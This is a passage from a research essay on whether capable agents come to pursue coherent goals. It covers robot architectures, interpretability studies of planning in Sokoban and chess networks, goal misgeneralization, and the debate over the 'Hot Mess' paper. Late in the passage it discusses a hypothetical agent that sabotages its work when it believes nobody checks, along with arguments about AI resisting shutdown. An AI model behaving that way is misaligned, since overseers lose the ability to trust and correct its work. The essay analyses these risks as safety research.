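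In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) turned this idea into a standard for judging agents. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, which no real computer can always find in time. They proposed requiring the best program instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Suppose a mail sorter receives one letter per second. A careful program sorts 99% of the letters it handles correctly but needs two seconds for each, so it misses half and sorts only about 50% of all the mail correctly. A crude rule that takes half a second and is right 90% of the time does much better. On a computer four times as fast, the careful program does better. The utility function measures how well the program does, and the program needn't contain it. A bounded-optimal agent could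 therefore be a planner, a set of reactions or a hybrid, and it may make individual choices that a perfect maximizer would not.

### What the research traditions converged on

Bryson's survey looks for design features that several research traditions adopted after years of practical use. The reasoning resembles an argument from evolution, where biologists take it as a sign that wings are useful when several lineages evolve them separately. Bryson finds three such features:

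- Modules. The program consists of fairly independent parts, each responsible for one ability.
- Ordered action selection. Some mechanism ranks the options or puts them in sequence, so that the agent considers only a few at a time.
- Parallel monitoring. Something keeps checking the surroundings while the agent works, and can interrupt it for a danger or an opportunity. It works like an alarm.

Builders of behavior-based robots started with modules and fast reactions, and later added memory and ordering. Horswill's tour-guide robot Polly, for example, stored its current destination and whether it was giving a tour.

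Planning systems changed in the opposite direction. PRS, which came out of a successor to the Shakey project, stores beliefs about the world, a set of desires, a library of partly written plans and a stack of intentions, the plans it is currently following. Only one plan controls the agent at a time, but new information can reorder the stack. A robot crossing a road has no time to make a new plan when a car appears, so it needs a ready-made procedure and a way to switch to it immediately.

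The other two systems began as general theories of thinking. Soar chooses actions by matching rules to the situation, and it solves problems by searching only when the rules don't settle what to do. It then saves the solution as a new rule so that it can react without searching the next time, somewhat as lever pressing became a habit in the rats. When its developers moved it into changing environments, they had to let programmers specify sequences of steps explicitly. ACT-R, a similar system for modeling human thought, originally had no way to limit itself to the rules for one problem. Its developers added one because they couldn't model mathematical skills without it.

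This evidence has several weaknesses. Bryson admits that a useless feature can spread because it comes with useful ones, and that a successful architecture can lack something important. The traditions were also in contact, since roboticists read each other's papers and the Soar researchers entered some of the same competitions as their rivals. Gat says that at least three groups reached the three-layer design more or less independently, which is stronger evidence, though they all had the same slow computers and poor sensors. Bryson had also already built a program with an ordered list of drives and a constant check for predators, and so may have been more likely to notice those features elsewhere.

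A larger doubt is whether the convergence is evidence about agents or about programmers. Bryson defines an architecture as a method of design and treats ease of use as a major reason for an architecture's success. Soar lost users to ACT-R largely because ACT-R was easier to work with, and researchers compared programming Soar to "teaching by brain surgery". Modules help engineers find mistakes, but training can adjust a network without anyone understanding it, so it may not need modules. Bryson does argue that evolution faces a similar problem, since simpler designs are easier to find by trial and error.

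This convergence partly matches the prediction that capable agents will come to maximize one goal. As engineers gave robots more to do, they added states that represent goals, mechanisms that keep a robot on a task, and rules for settling conflicts. PRS and 3T, for example, have explicit goals, unlike Allen's lower layers. These additions reduce the waste that Grace describes, and engineers made them because they could see that waste.

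But the engineers mostly did not give robots a common scale for comparing all their possible goals. PRS instead has a stack, Bryson's program has a fixed list, and an ATLANTIS sequencer has instructions for particular contingencies. The planner in 3T reasons about deadlines and resources, but only within a set of tasks that a person has chosen. PRS's desires are behaviors that the system might carry out, whereas Shakey's goals were descriptions of how the world should be.

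The alarm is compatible with either view, because even a perfect maximizer would benefit from one if its computer were too slow to recalculate everything whenever something moved. An agent with a fixed list of priorities may also choose consistently. So the engineers' designs show that robots became more capable without anyone writing their preferences down as a single utility function, but they don't show that those preferences were incoherent.

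The goals also came from outside the robots and didn't last. Alfred had no goal involving the coffeepot after the delivery. Omohundro's argument requires a system with a goal that concerns its own future beyond the current job, and these designs have no such goal unless an engineer adds one.

### Two speeds in learned robots

Many leading robots of 2025 and 2026 also combine slow reasoning with fast movement, but they use trained networks for both. They are usually built from vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, and vision-language-action models, which produce movements.

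Helix, which the humanoid robot company Figure announced in February 2025, has a slow network and a fast one. The slow network has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and processes camera images and a spoken or written request 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers to the fast network, which has 80 million parameters and sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each update from the slow network. Helix 02, from January 2026, added a third network that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the whole body balanced.

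In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, which uses a single model for both jobs. When asked to clean a kitchen, the model first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces 50 small movements that cover the next second. It generates new instructions less often than new movements.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") breaks a job into steps and passes each one in words to a vision-language-action model, which carries it out. The second model can also write down some reasoning before it moves. For the first Gemini Robotics model, in March 2025, the company reported a delay of about a quarter of a second between seeing and acting, with 50 movements a second.

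Later versions kept this division. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said that version 1.6 of the reasoning model specialized in planning tasks and detecting whether they had succeeded, among other things. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that its successor, ER 2, followed its own progress on live video and could divide a task between a wheeled robot and a humanoid. ER 2 came with a new vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2. Google DeepMind (2026) also released a smaller vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data.

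*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next vision-language-action model in November and called it the company's most capable so far, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

| System | What reasons | What moves the robot | How the goal reaches the part that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred (1993) | A search program | Hand-written behaviors | The sequencer selects a behavior |
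| Helix (2025) | A network running 7–9 times a second | A network running 200 times a second | As a list of numbers |
| π0.5 (2025) | A model that writes the next step | The same model, 50 movements a second | As words the model has written |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 and 2 | A separate reasoning model | A vision-language-action model | As instructions in words |

These systems do resemble the three-layer robots, but that is weak evidence of independent convergence because their designers knew about the earlier robots. Figure also borrowed the names "System 1" and "System 2" from a well-known theory of fast and slow thinking in people. The oldest reason for the split still applies, though. A large model takes too long to produce each movement, and a robot that pauses to think while carrying a glass may drop it. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that robots have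 to match their reasoning to the speed of the physical world. The split doesn't require two separate networks, since π0.5 uses one model that alternates between slow and fast work.

One important difference from Alfred is that a higher layer now does some of the failure detection. Alfred's wall follower stopped itself when it lost the wall, whereas a Gemini reasoning model can use video to check whether a step has worked. This catches many more kinds of failure, including some that nobody anticipated, but a slower model may detect a failure too late.

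The fast part now also has information about the goal. Alfred's wall follower did the same thing on every errand. A vision-language-action model gets an instruction, so "pick up the red cup" and "pick up the blue cup" produce different movements in the same kitchen. This makes a robot much easier to assign to new tasks than Tooth was, because a person can change its task with a sentence. The robot will still manage only tasks close enough to its training.

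The main goal still comes from a person and lasts as long as the task. The published division of labor doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task, or a single scale for comparing every request the robot might get. But the reasoning part is usually built on a general-purpose model, and training could have given that model lasting tendencies that aren't in any instruction.

Goals have become harder to locate. Alfred's destination was an entry in a program that anyone could read. π0.5 outputs its next step in plain words, though these may leave out some of what determines its movements. In Helix, a list of numbers passes between the two networks, and no designer assigned those numbers a meaning. Figure trained the networks together, which produced whatever numbers made the robot's movements match the examples. The numbers might represent an outcome, such as the cup being in the cupboard,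 or only the next motion of the hand, and we can't tell which from the design.

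## Whether trained networks learn to plan

Helix's design doesn't show what the numbers inside it represent, but researchers can experiment on a trained network to find out. Hand-built robots may be a poor guide to the results, because training keeps whatever structure scores well, not one that someone chose.

### Learning or design

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton explained that built-in knowledge helps at first but eventually hinders progress, while computation keeps getting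 cheaper. He concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, and let these methods discover how to deal with things like space and objects. If he is right, the layers and sequencers of the 1990s were stopgaps until search and learning could replace them.

Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* six days later. He pointed out that networks recognize images as well as they do because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the rest of the architecture, the training data and the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human design, since the human work has only moved elsewhere. Leaving knowledge out can also do harm. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that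 stop signs are red.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about facts than about what to count. Sutton compares how well methods eventually perform, while Brooks adds up everything they require. Both points matter for planning, because nobody writes a planner into the networks described below, but people choose tasks that may reward planning and architectures that may make it easy to learn.

### Reading a plan and changing it

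While a network runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To look for a plan in them, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as which way the agent will go when it reaches a certain square. The simplest kind of probe scores each direction by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, then predicts the direction with the highest score. If h is the list of activations and p is the list of weights for "up", the score for "up" is h·p.

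A probe might succeed by working out the answer itself, so researchers compare it with one that gets only the picture of the board, or the activations of an untrained network. Even if the information is in the network, it may have no effect on what the agent does. The second step is therefore to change the activations until the probe gives a different answer, and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match. The smallest change that raises a score to some higher level α gives

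h′ = h + p(α − h·p)/(p·p)

For example, if the activations are h = (1, 2) and p = (1, 1), the score is 3. To raise it to 5, we add 1 to each activation, which gives (2, 3). A real network has many more activations, but the calculation is the same. This method changes the supposed plan directly, whereas devaluation tests on rats change the value of the outcome and leave the animal to work out how to act.

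### A network that plays Sokoban

Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level may become impossible to solve. Sokoban therefore doesn't meet Kirsh's condition for acting without reasoning, which is that no action should have irreversibly bad effects.

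Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The training was "model-free", meaning the network got rewards but no model of the game or planning program. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board and runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, while a network designed around simulating future moves solved 84%. That difference fits Sutton's lesson. The results also fit Brooks's lesson, because a network with similar memory but no layout matching the board solved only 74%.

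Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. One of their criteria was that a planner should do better with more time to think. When they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. It could also handle seven boxes with little loss in performance. These results are hard to explain with a memorized list of moves, but they don't show what the network was doing with the extra time.

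Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked inside a network of the same kind. Their best probe predicted which way a box would leave each square, with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. When they changed the activations to send a box in another direction, the agent pushed it that way 49% of the time. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases. Many failures were pushes that would have trapped the box, for example against a wall. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. Robustly goal-directed behavior would look like this recovery, since the boxes still reach the targets by a different route.

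Extra thinking time made the network's predicted plans longer and more accurate. With six thinking steps, the network solved 4.7% more levels. In the levels it could solve only with this extra time, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

The agent had also found a way to get extra thinking time by itself. It sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to think this was useful. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. New networks trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving often stood still instead. The circling may be a consistent choice, since the agent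 gives up a little reward to avoid a mistake it can't undo. An observer who measured only distance would call it dithering, like that of the animal that walked back and forth between food and water.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained their own network of the same type and used probes to draw its plan on the board after each tick. The drawings showed routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence comes from examples, so it is weaker than the rest.

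To test influence, they built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, half for redirecting the agent itself and half for redirecting a box. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never goes here" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted only if the agent then solved the level the long way. These are the results for the network's last layer:

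| What they redirected | Success | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions on boxes worked less often in the earlier layers, 56% and 73% of the time. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation, as would be expected if the network uses that computation to improve its plan.

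### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the method from the network's weights. It stores its plan in "path channels". Each is a grid with one number per square, and most of them stand for a single direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box there will go right. The network fills in these grids roughly as follows:

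1. It puts high numbers on squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. On each tick, the weights spread a high number to the next square in the same direction. Weaker weights let the route turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

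Erasing what the network had stored in its 59 path channels lowered its success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. The researchers also used their explanation to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

The method is much like the one Mataric gave Toto, in which activation spread from a destination through a map until it reached the robot. No person wrote it into the Sokoban network, so the resemblance is better evidence than agreement among roboticists who read each other's papers. The evidence is still not fully independent, because people chose an architecture in which each square's numbers affect those of its neighbors, and spreading is the natural way to plan in such a network.

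Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. In 2024 several of the same researchers reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. The later work found competing routes and a way to choose between them, though the choice depends partly on which route connects first. By the definitions used here, the network has a represented goal, because it has channels that mark the targets and uses them to find routes and replace ones that fail.

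The agent's goal also differs slightly from its training reward. Training penalized every step, but the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because they join up sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a network can learn a goal that only approximates its reward, while its planning method still usually produces the rewarded behavior.

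The network's goal also lasts only as long as the level. Unlike Shakey, the network doesn't need an operator to tell it to put boxes on targets, but its plan covers only the boxes and targets in the current level. A network whose goals included playing another level would have to be very different.

### Chess without search, and look-ahead inside the network

Strong chess networks usually have a planner to copy, unlike the Sokoban network. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained one on evaluations by Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves. Their network plays without a separate search program, and Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, credit it with grandmaster strength. This resembles Schoppers's universal plans, in which the planner runs beforehand so that the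 robot can react immediately.

But a network may look ahead internally even without a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela, with the engine's search turned off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then goes to h4 and checkmates. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, it should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

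They tested this in three ways. In the first, they changed the board slightly, ran the network again, and copied the activations for a single square from that run into the original one. When that square was the destination of the third move, such as h4, the copying typically lowered the probability the network gave the right first move by enough to reduce 50% to 13%. Copying the activations for the most important of the unrelated squares would have reduced it only to about 37%.

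In the second test, they blocked a connection that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. To do this, they set one number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. In a third test, a probe correctly identified the destination of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

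This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. However, Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, and they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. They note that the network of Ruoss and colleagues is similar in structure and strength, so it may look ahead too. If it does, the two 2024 results don't conflict. Removing the search program would change where the look-ahead happens, and perhaps how much there is, but would not show that a network can play well just by reacting to the current position.

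*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to later moves. The network used information about the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh, which seems to be near its limit. It also considered alternatives. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one of two good lines of play, the network often switched to the other. But the results varied a lot with the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues had blocked mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. So the network seems to have several specialized ways of looking ahead for different types of position.

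### A good plan that the network doesn't follow

Look-ahead doesn't always determine which move Leela's network makes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have made if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the right move at some earlier layer and then changed to a wrong one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The tests that Jenner and colleagues used gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead along the winning line.

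The right move was usually risky. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network was generally biased toward safe play. When they shifted its activations to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

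This looks a lot like arbitration in a behavior-based robot. One process finds a winning sacrifice, another favors safety, and the second suppresses the first. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of these puzzles, that output rated the right move above the one the network chose. If we treat the estimate as the network's preference, the network is incoherent in these positions, because it chooses moves with worse estimated outcomes. That is a generous reading, since the output was trained to predict results, and the network doesn't use it to pick moves when it plays alone.

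The reward doesn't seem to be at fault either. The network was trained to match the choices of a search program, and on these puzzles that program put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. Such positions are probably just very rare in ordinary games. The last layer makes the network much stronger overall, so a safety rule that sometimes overrides a good plan can still be worth having. This is close to Bales's point that optimization removes inconsistencies mainly where they are harmful. In the complete engine, enough search corrects the mistake, though less would be needed if the engine used the output of the second-to-last layer.

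### The coin at the end of the level

A network can also learn, or appear to learn, to pursue the wrong thing. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still skillfully reached the right-hand end but often missed the coin, even though only the coin had ever earned them a reward.

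The agent is usually described as having learned the wrong goal, to reach the end of the level, but it could instead have learned a set of reactions, such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way". Going right and heading for the end wall require the same actions in nearly all of these levels, so the experiment doesn't show which one the agent learned. A better test would put a wall across the level, so that the agent has to go back to the left first to reach the end. An agent with the goal should turn around, while one with the reactions should keep running into the wall.

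In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with more varied training. When the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The old reaction no longer worked well, so training favored a different behavior. But "move toward the coin when it is on the screen" is also a reaction, and the agents' success in the new levels doesn't rule it out.

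A later paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), raises a similar doubt about scores. Its standard agent did slightly better than a baseline when the coin moved, but plausibly only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The paper also describes an agent that trained with the coin always on the right, then kept learning without reward in levels where the coin had moved, and came to pursue the coin. The original training fitted the goals of going right and reaching the coin equally well, so which one an agent learns must depend partly on the learning method.

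Mazes are better for telling goals from reactions, because the agent often has to move away from its destination to get there. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze-solving network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to where the two routes split. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the agent to other places by changing those channels.

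This network seems to be drawn to at least two places, and the situation affects which one it heads for, as with the hungry and thirsty animals in Tyrrell's simulations. Saying that it learned the wrong goal fits badly, because it sometimes pursues the right one. A list of simple reactions doesn't fit well either, because a rule like "go up and right" would get stuck in many mazes. An agent drawn to two places can still be coherent if it consistently values both the cheese and the corner and goes to whichever is worth the trip. To find out whether this network does that, we would need to offer it many pairs of trips and check whether the same values explain all its choices.

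### Why general agents need a model of the world

The experiments so far concern particular networks. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about any agent, however it works inside, that can reach many different goals. They make these assumptions:

- The agent perceives the whole state of its environment, and what happens next depends only on that state, the agent's action and chance.
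- The agent takes a goal as an input, such as getting the environment into some desired state, and chooses its actions accordingly.
- For a large and varied set of such goals, some with several steps, its chance of success never falls too far below the best possible.

The agent's policy therefore contains an accurate model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each result.

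A hypothetical example shows why goals that span many actions matter. Suppose a door opens with some fixed probability each time a robot pushes it. The robot will push ten times, closing the door after each success. Before it starts, it must choose whether to win if the door opens at most k times or if it opens more than k times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. We repeat the choice for every k from 0 to 9. If the robot picks "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7, the probability that the door opens on each push must be between about 0.65 and 0.74, because outside that range the robot would have switched at a different k.

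With a single push, we could learn from the agent's choice only whether the probability is above or below one half. With 100 pushes and a switch at k = 70, we could narrow it down to between 0.694 and 0.704. The longer the goals an agent can handle well, the more exactly its choices have to reflect how the world works. If it sometimes picks the less likely option, our estimate is less precise. We could build a model of the whole environment by repeating this for other actions and situations.

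This fits the record of the early robots quite well. Herbert had one job and needed no map, while Toto, which could go to any landmark a person chose, was given a map by Mataric. The Sokoban network has only one kind of goal, and Taufeeque and colleagues found only part of a model in it. The theorem also partially answers Brooks, who thought the world could serve as its own model. A robot can rely on the world in place of an internal model for a few fixed tasks, but not for a large range of long ones. Since robots rarely perceive the whole state of their surroundings, the result applies to them only as an idealization.

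However, "contain" is meant weakly here, and the theorem alone doesn't show that the agent looks ahead. A table that listed the best action for every state and every goal would also satisfy the theorem. We could recover the door's probability from the table's entries, but a robot using the table would never predict anything. Ginsberg's counting argument suggests that such a table would usually be too big to build, so an agent with these abilities would probably store its knowledge more compactly.

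The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has one goal. Its proof assumes an agent that will pursue whichever of many goals it receives. Knowing how often the door opens is equally useful to a robot that has to leave the room and one that has to keep people out. An agent general enough to meet the theorem's conditions would probably understand what being switched off leads to, if that can happen in its environment. But Omohundro's argument also needs the agent to have a lasting reason to prevent it, and that reason would have to come from somewhere else, such as the agent's instructions or training.

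## How consistently language-model agents pursue goals

A language-model agent can get a goal from its instructions or from its training. Someone tells it what to do, and a program runs the model repeatedly, showing it the result of each action, until the task is finished. Researchers can't simply read either kind of goal from the trained network, so they often study consistency by asking a model the same thing many times and comparing the answers.

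### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being inconsistent. The idea came from a 2023 blog post in which co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. In a small survey for the post, four people listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans and organizations. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals would explain their behavior. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

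These are the opinions of eleven people, and the question about coherence mixes having one simple goal, as a thermostat does, with having parts that rarely work against each other, which could be true of an organization with many goals. A comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* agrees that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* finds the post's arguments reasonable but too weak for its conclusions.

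The 2026 study replaced opinions with a measurement. Suppose an agent attempts the same software repair 30 times, and a certain test passes in 24 of them. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is the average squared distance from 1, which is 6/30 = 0.20. It has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Here the average is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance measures how much the results scatter around their average, and it accounts for the other 0.16 of the total error. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, which here is 0.16/0.20, or 80%. A model that fails the same way every time scores 0%. For a set of questions, they divide the summed variances by the summed errors.

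The experiments used three leading models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about an AI's own attitudes, for instance toward being disconnected. The models answered each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the sample questions shown before the real one also varied, so the variance includes sensitivity to irrelevant context.

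### Longer attempts and larger models

The clearest result is that, across the tasks, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The questions that led to longer attempts were also harder, so for the science questions and software repairs, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of attempts at the same question or repair with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as successful, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

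Extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause this by itself. Giving models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the model was already having trouble with the question.

Model size had mixed effects on consistency. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as consistent or became less so, but the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models also became somewhat less consistent on the hardest questions as they got larger, while the Llama 3 models did not.

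An experiment with much smaller networks showed a stronger trend. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function. Each network then made 2,048 moves from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks made less error, and scatter accounted for a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the scatter is between different starting points, not between repeated attempts from the same one.

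In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues took the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What error-incoherence can hide

A ratio can rise because its top gets bigger or because its bottom gets smaller. Compare two invented models:

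| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% |

Model B has a quarter of model A's error and less variance, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because its bias is lower by a larger factor than its variance.

On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If the agent passes with probability m, the error is 1 − m and the variance is m(1 − m), so dividing the variance by the error gives m. An agent that passes 3 times in 30 has an error-incoherence of 10%, and one that passes 27 times has 90%. So a model that goes from always failing a hard test to sometimes passing it will look more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises the related objection that the results may also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to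 do with the particular models.

This arithmetic doesn't account for the finding about longer attempts, because their average score was about the same as that of the shorter ones. An agent that always passes one of two tests and never passes the other has an error-incoherence of 0%, while an agent that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 50%. When average scores are equal, the ratio does measure whether the same things go wrong each time, as it should.

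*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post from February 2026, gives a more extreme example than model B. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfect, yet nearly all its error would count as incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. The post also objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes the exceptions, when in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved as models got larger.

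The authors agreed that they had overstated some implications and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, so the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. But Sohl-Dickstein defended the measure. He argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but hardly at all on how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth finding out which kind will remain. If a powerful model still fails occasionally, we are better off if its failures don't all further the same goal.

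That is right if the failures are random, but the measure can't distinguish random failures from conditional ones. Suppose an agent sabotages its work whenever something in the context suggests that nobody will check it, and this happens in one run out of twenty. The agent pursues its goal with complete consistency, but because it passes the test in 95% of runs, its error-incoherence is 95%. In reply to a similar worry, Sohl-Dickstein said that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome we don't want, but that holds only if the model does the same thing in every run.

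Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they measure bias against the right answer and don't try to extract hidden goals, so a steady error could come from either a hidden goal or ignorance. They also chose tasks where they thought training had rewarded the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, a better model will pursue it more reliably, and they worry that this kind of bias would eventually dominate. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single ratio combines failures with different causes and remedies.

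Hägele and colleagues also give a general reason to expect inconsistency, which is that almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave over time amount to optimizing a fixed quantity. In a passage in the blog post, Claude Opus 4.5 replies that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work hard for every such property. But developers are working hard on agents that can finish long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to think the developers will fail.

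A more basic limitation for the argument about coherent goals is that the study measures mistakes, and even an agent with consistent preferences can make scattered mistakes.

### Contradictions in newer models

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested newer models with a different measure. Their 16 ordinary models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They point out that even a coherent agent may give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent doesn't care about the answer. So their 175 short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, have a clear meaning and either high stakes or a fairly obvious answer.

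Each model answered each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if nobody could sincerely hold both. If p is the share of answers in a group, the score for the question is

H = −Σ p ln p

and e^H is the effective number of positions the model takes. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, this number is 1.22. If the answers split evenly between two positions, it is 2. The ordinary models averaged about 1.06, and each of them took the same position all 20 times on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

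Graham and colleagues don't claim that these results prove the models are coherent. They chose questions on which they thought a model should be consistent, and developers train models to answer many of the same questions properly. They also tested separate answers, not long tasks. Still, if the models were as erratic as the phrase "hot mess" suggests, some inconsistency should have appeared in these tests. Graham and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the Hot Mess study and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size. Both studies' findings can be true, because a larger model can vary less overall while variance makes up more of its remaining error.

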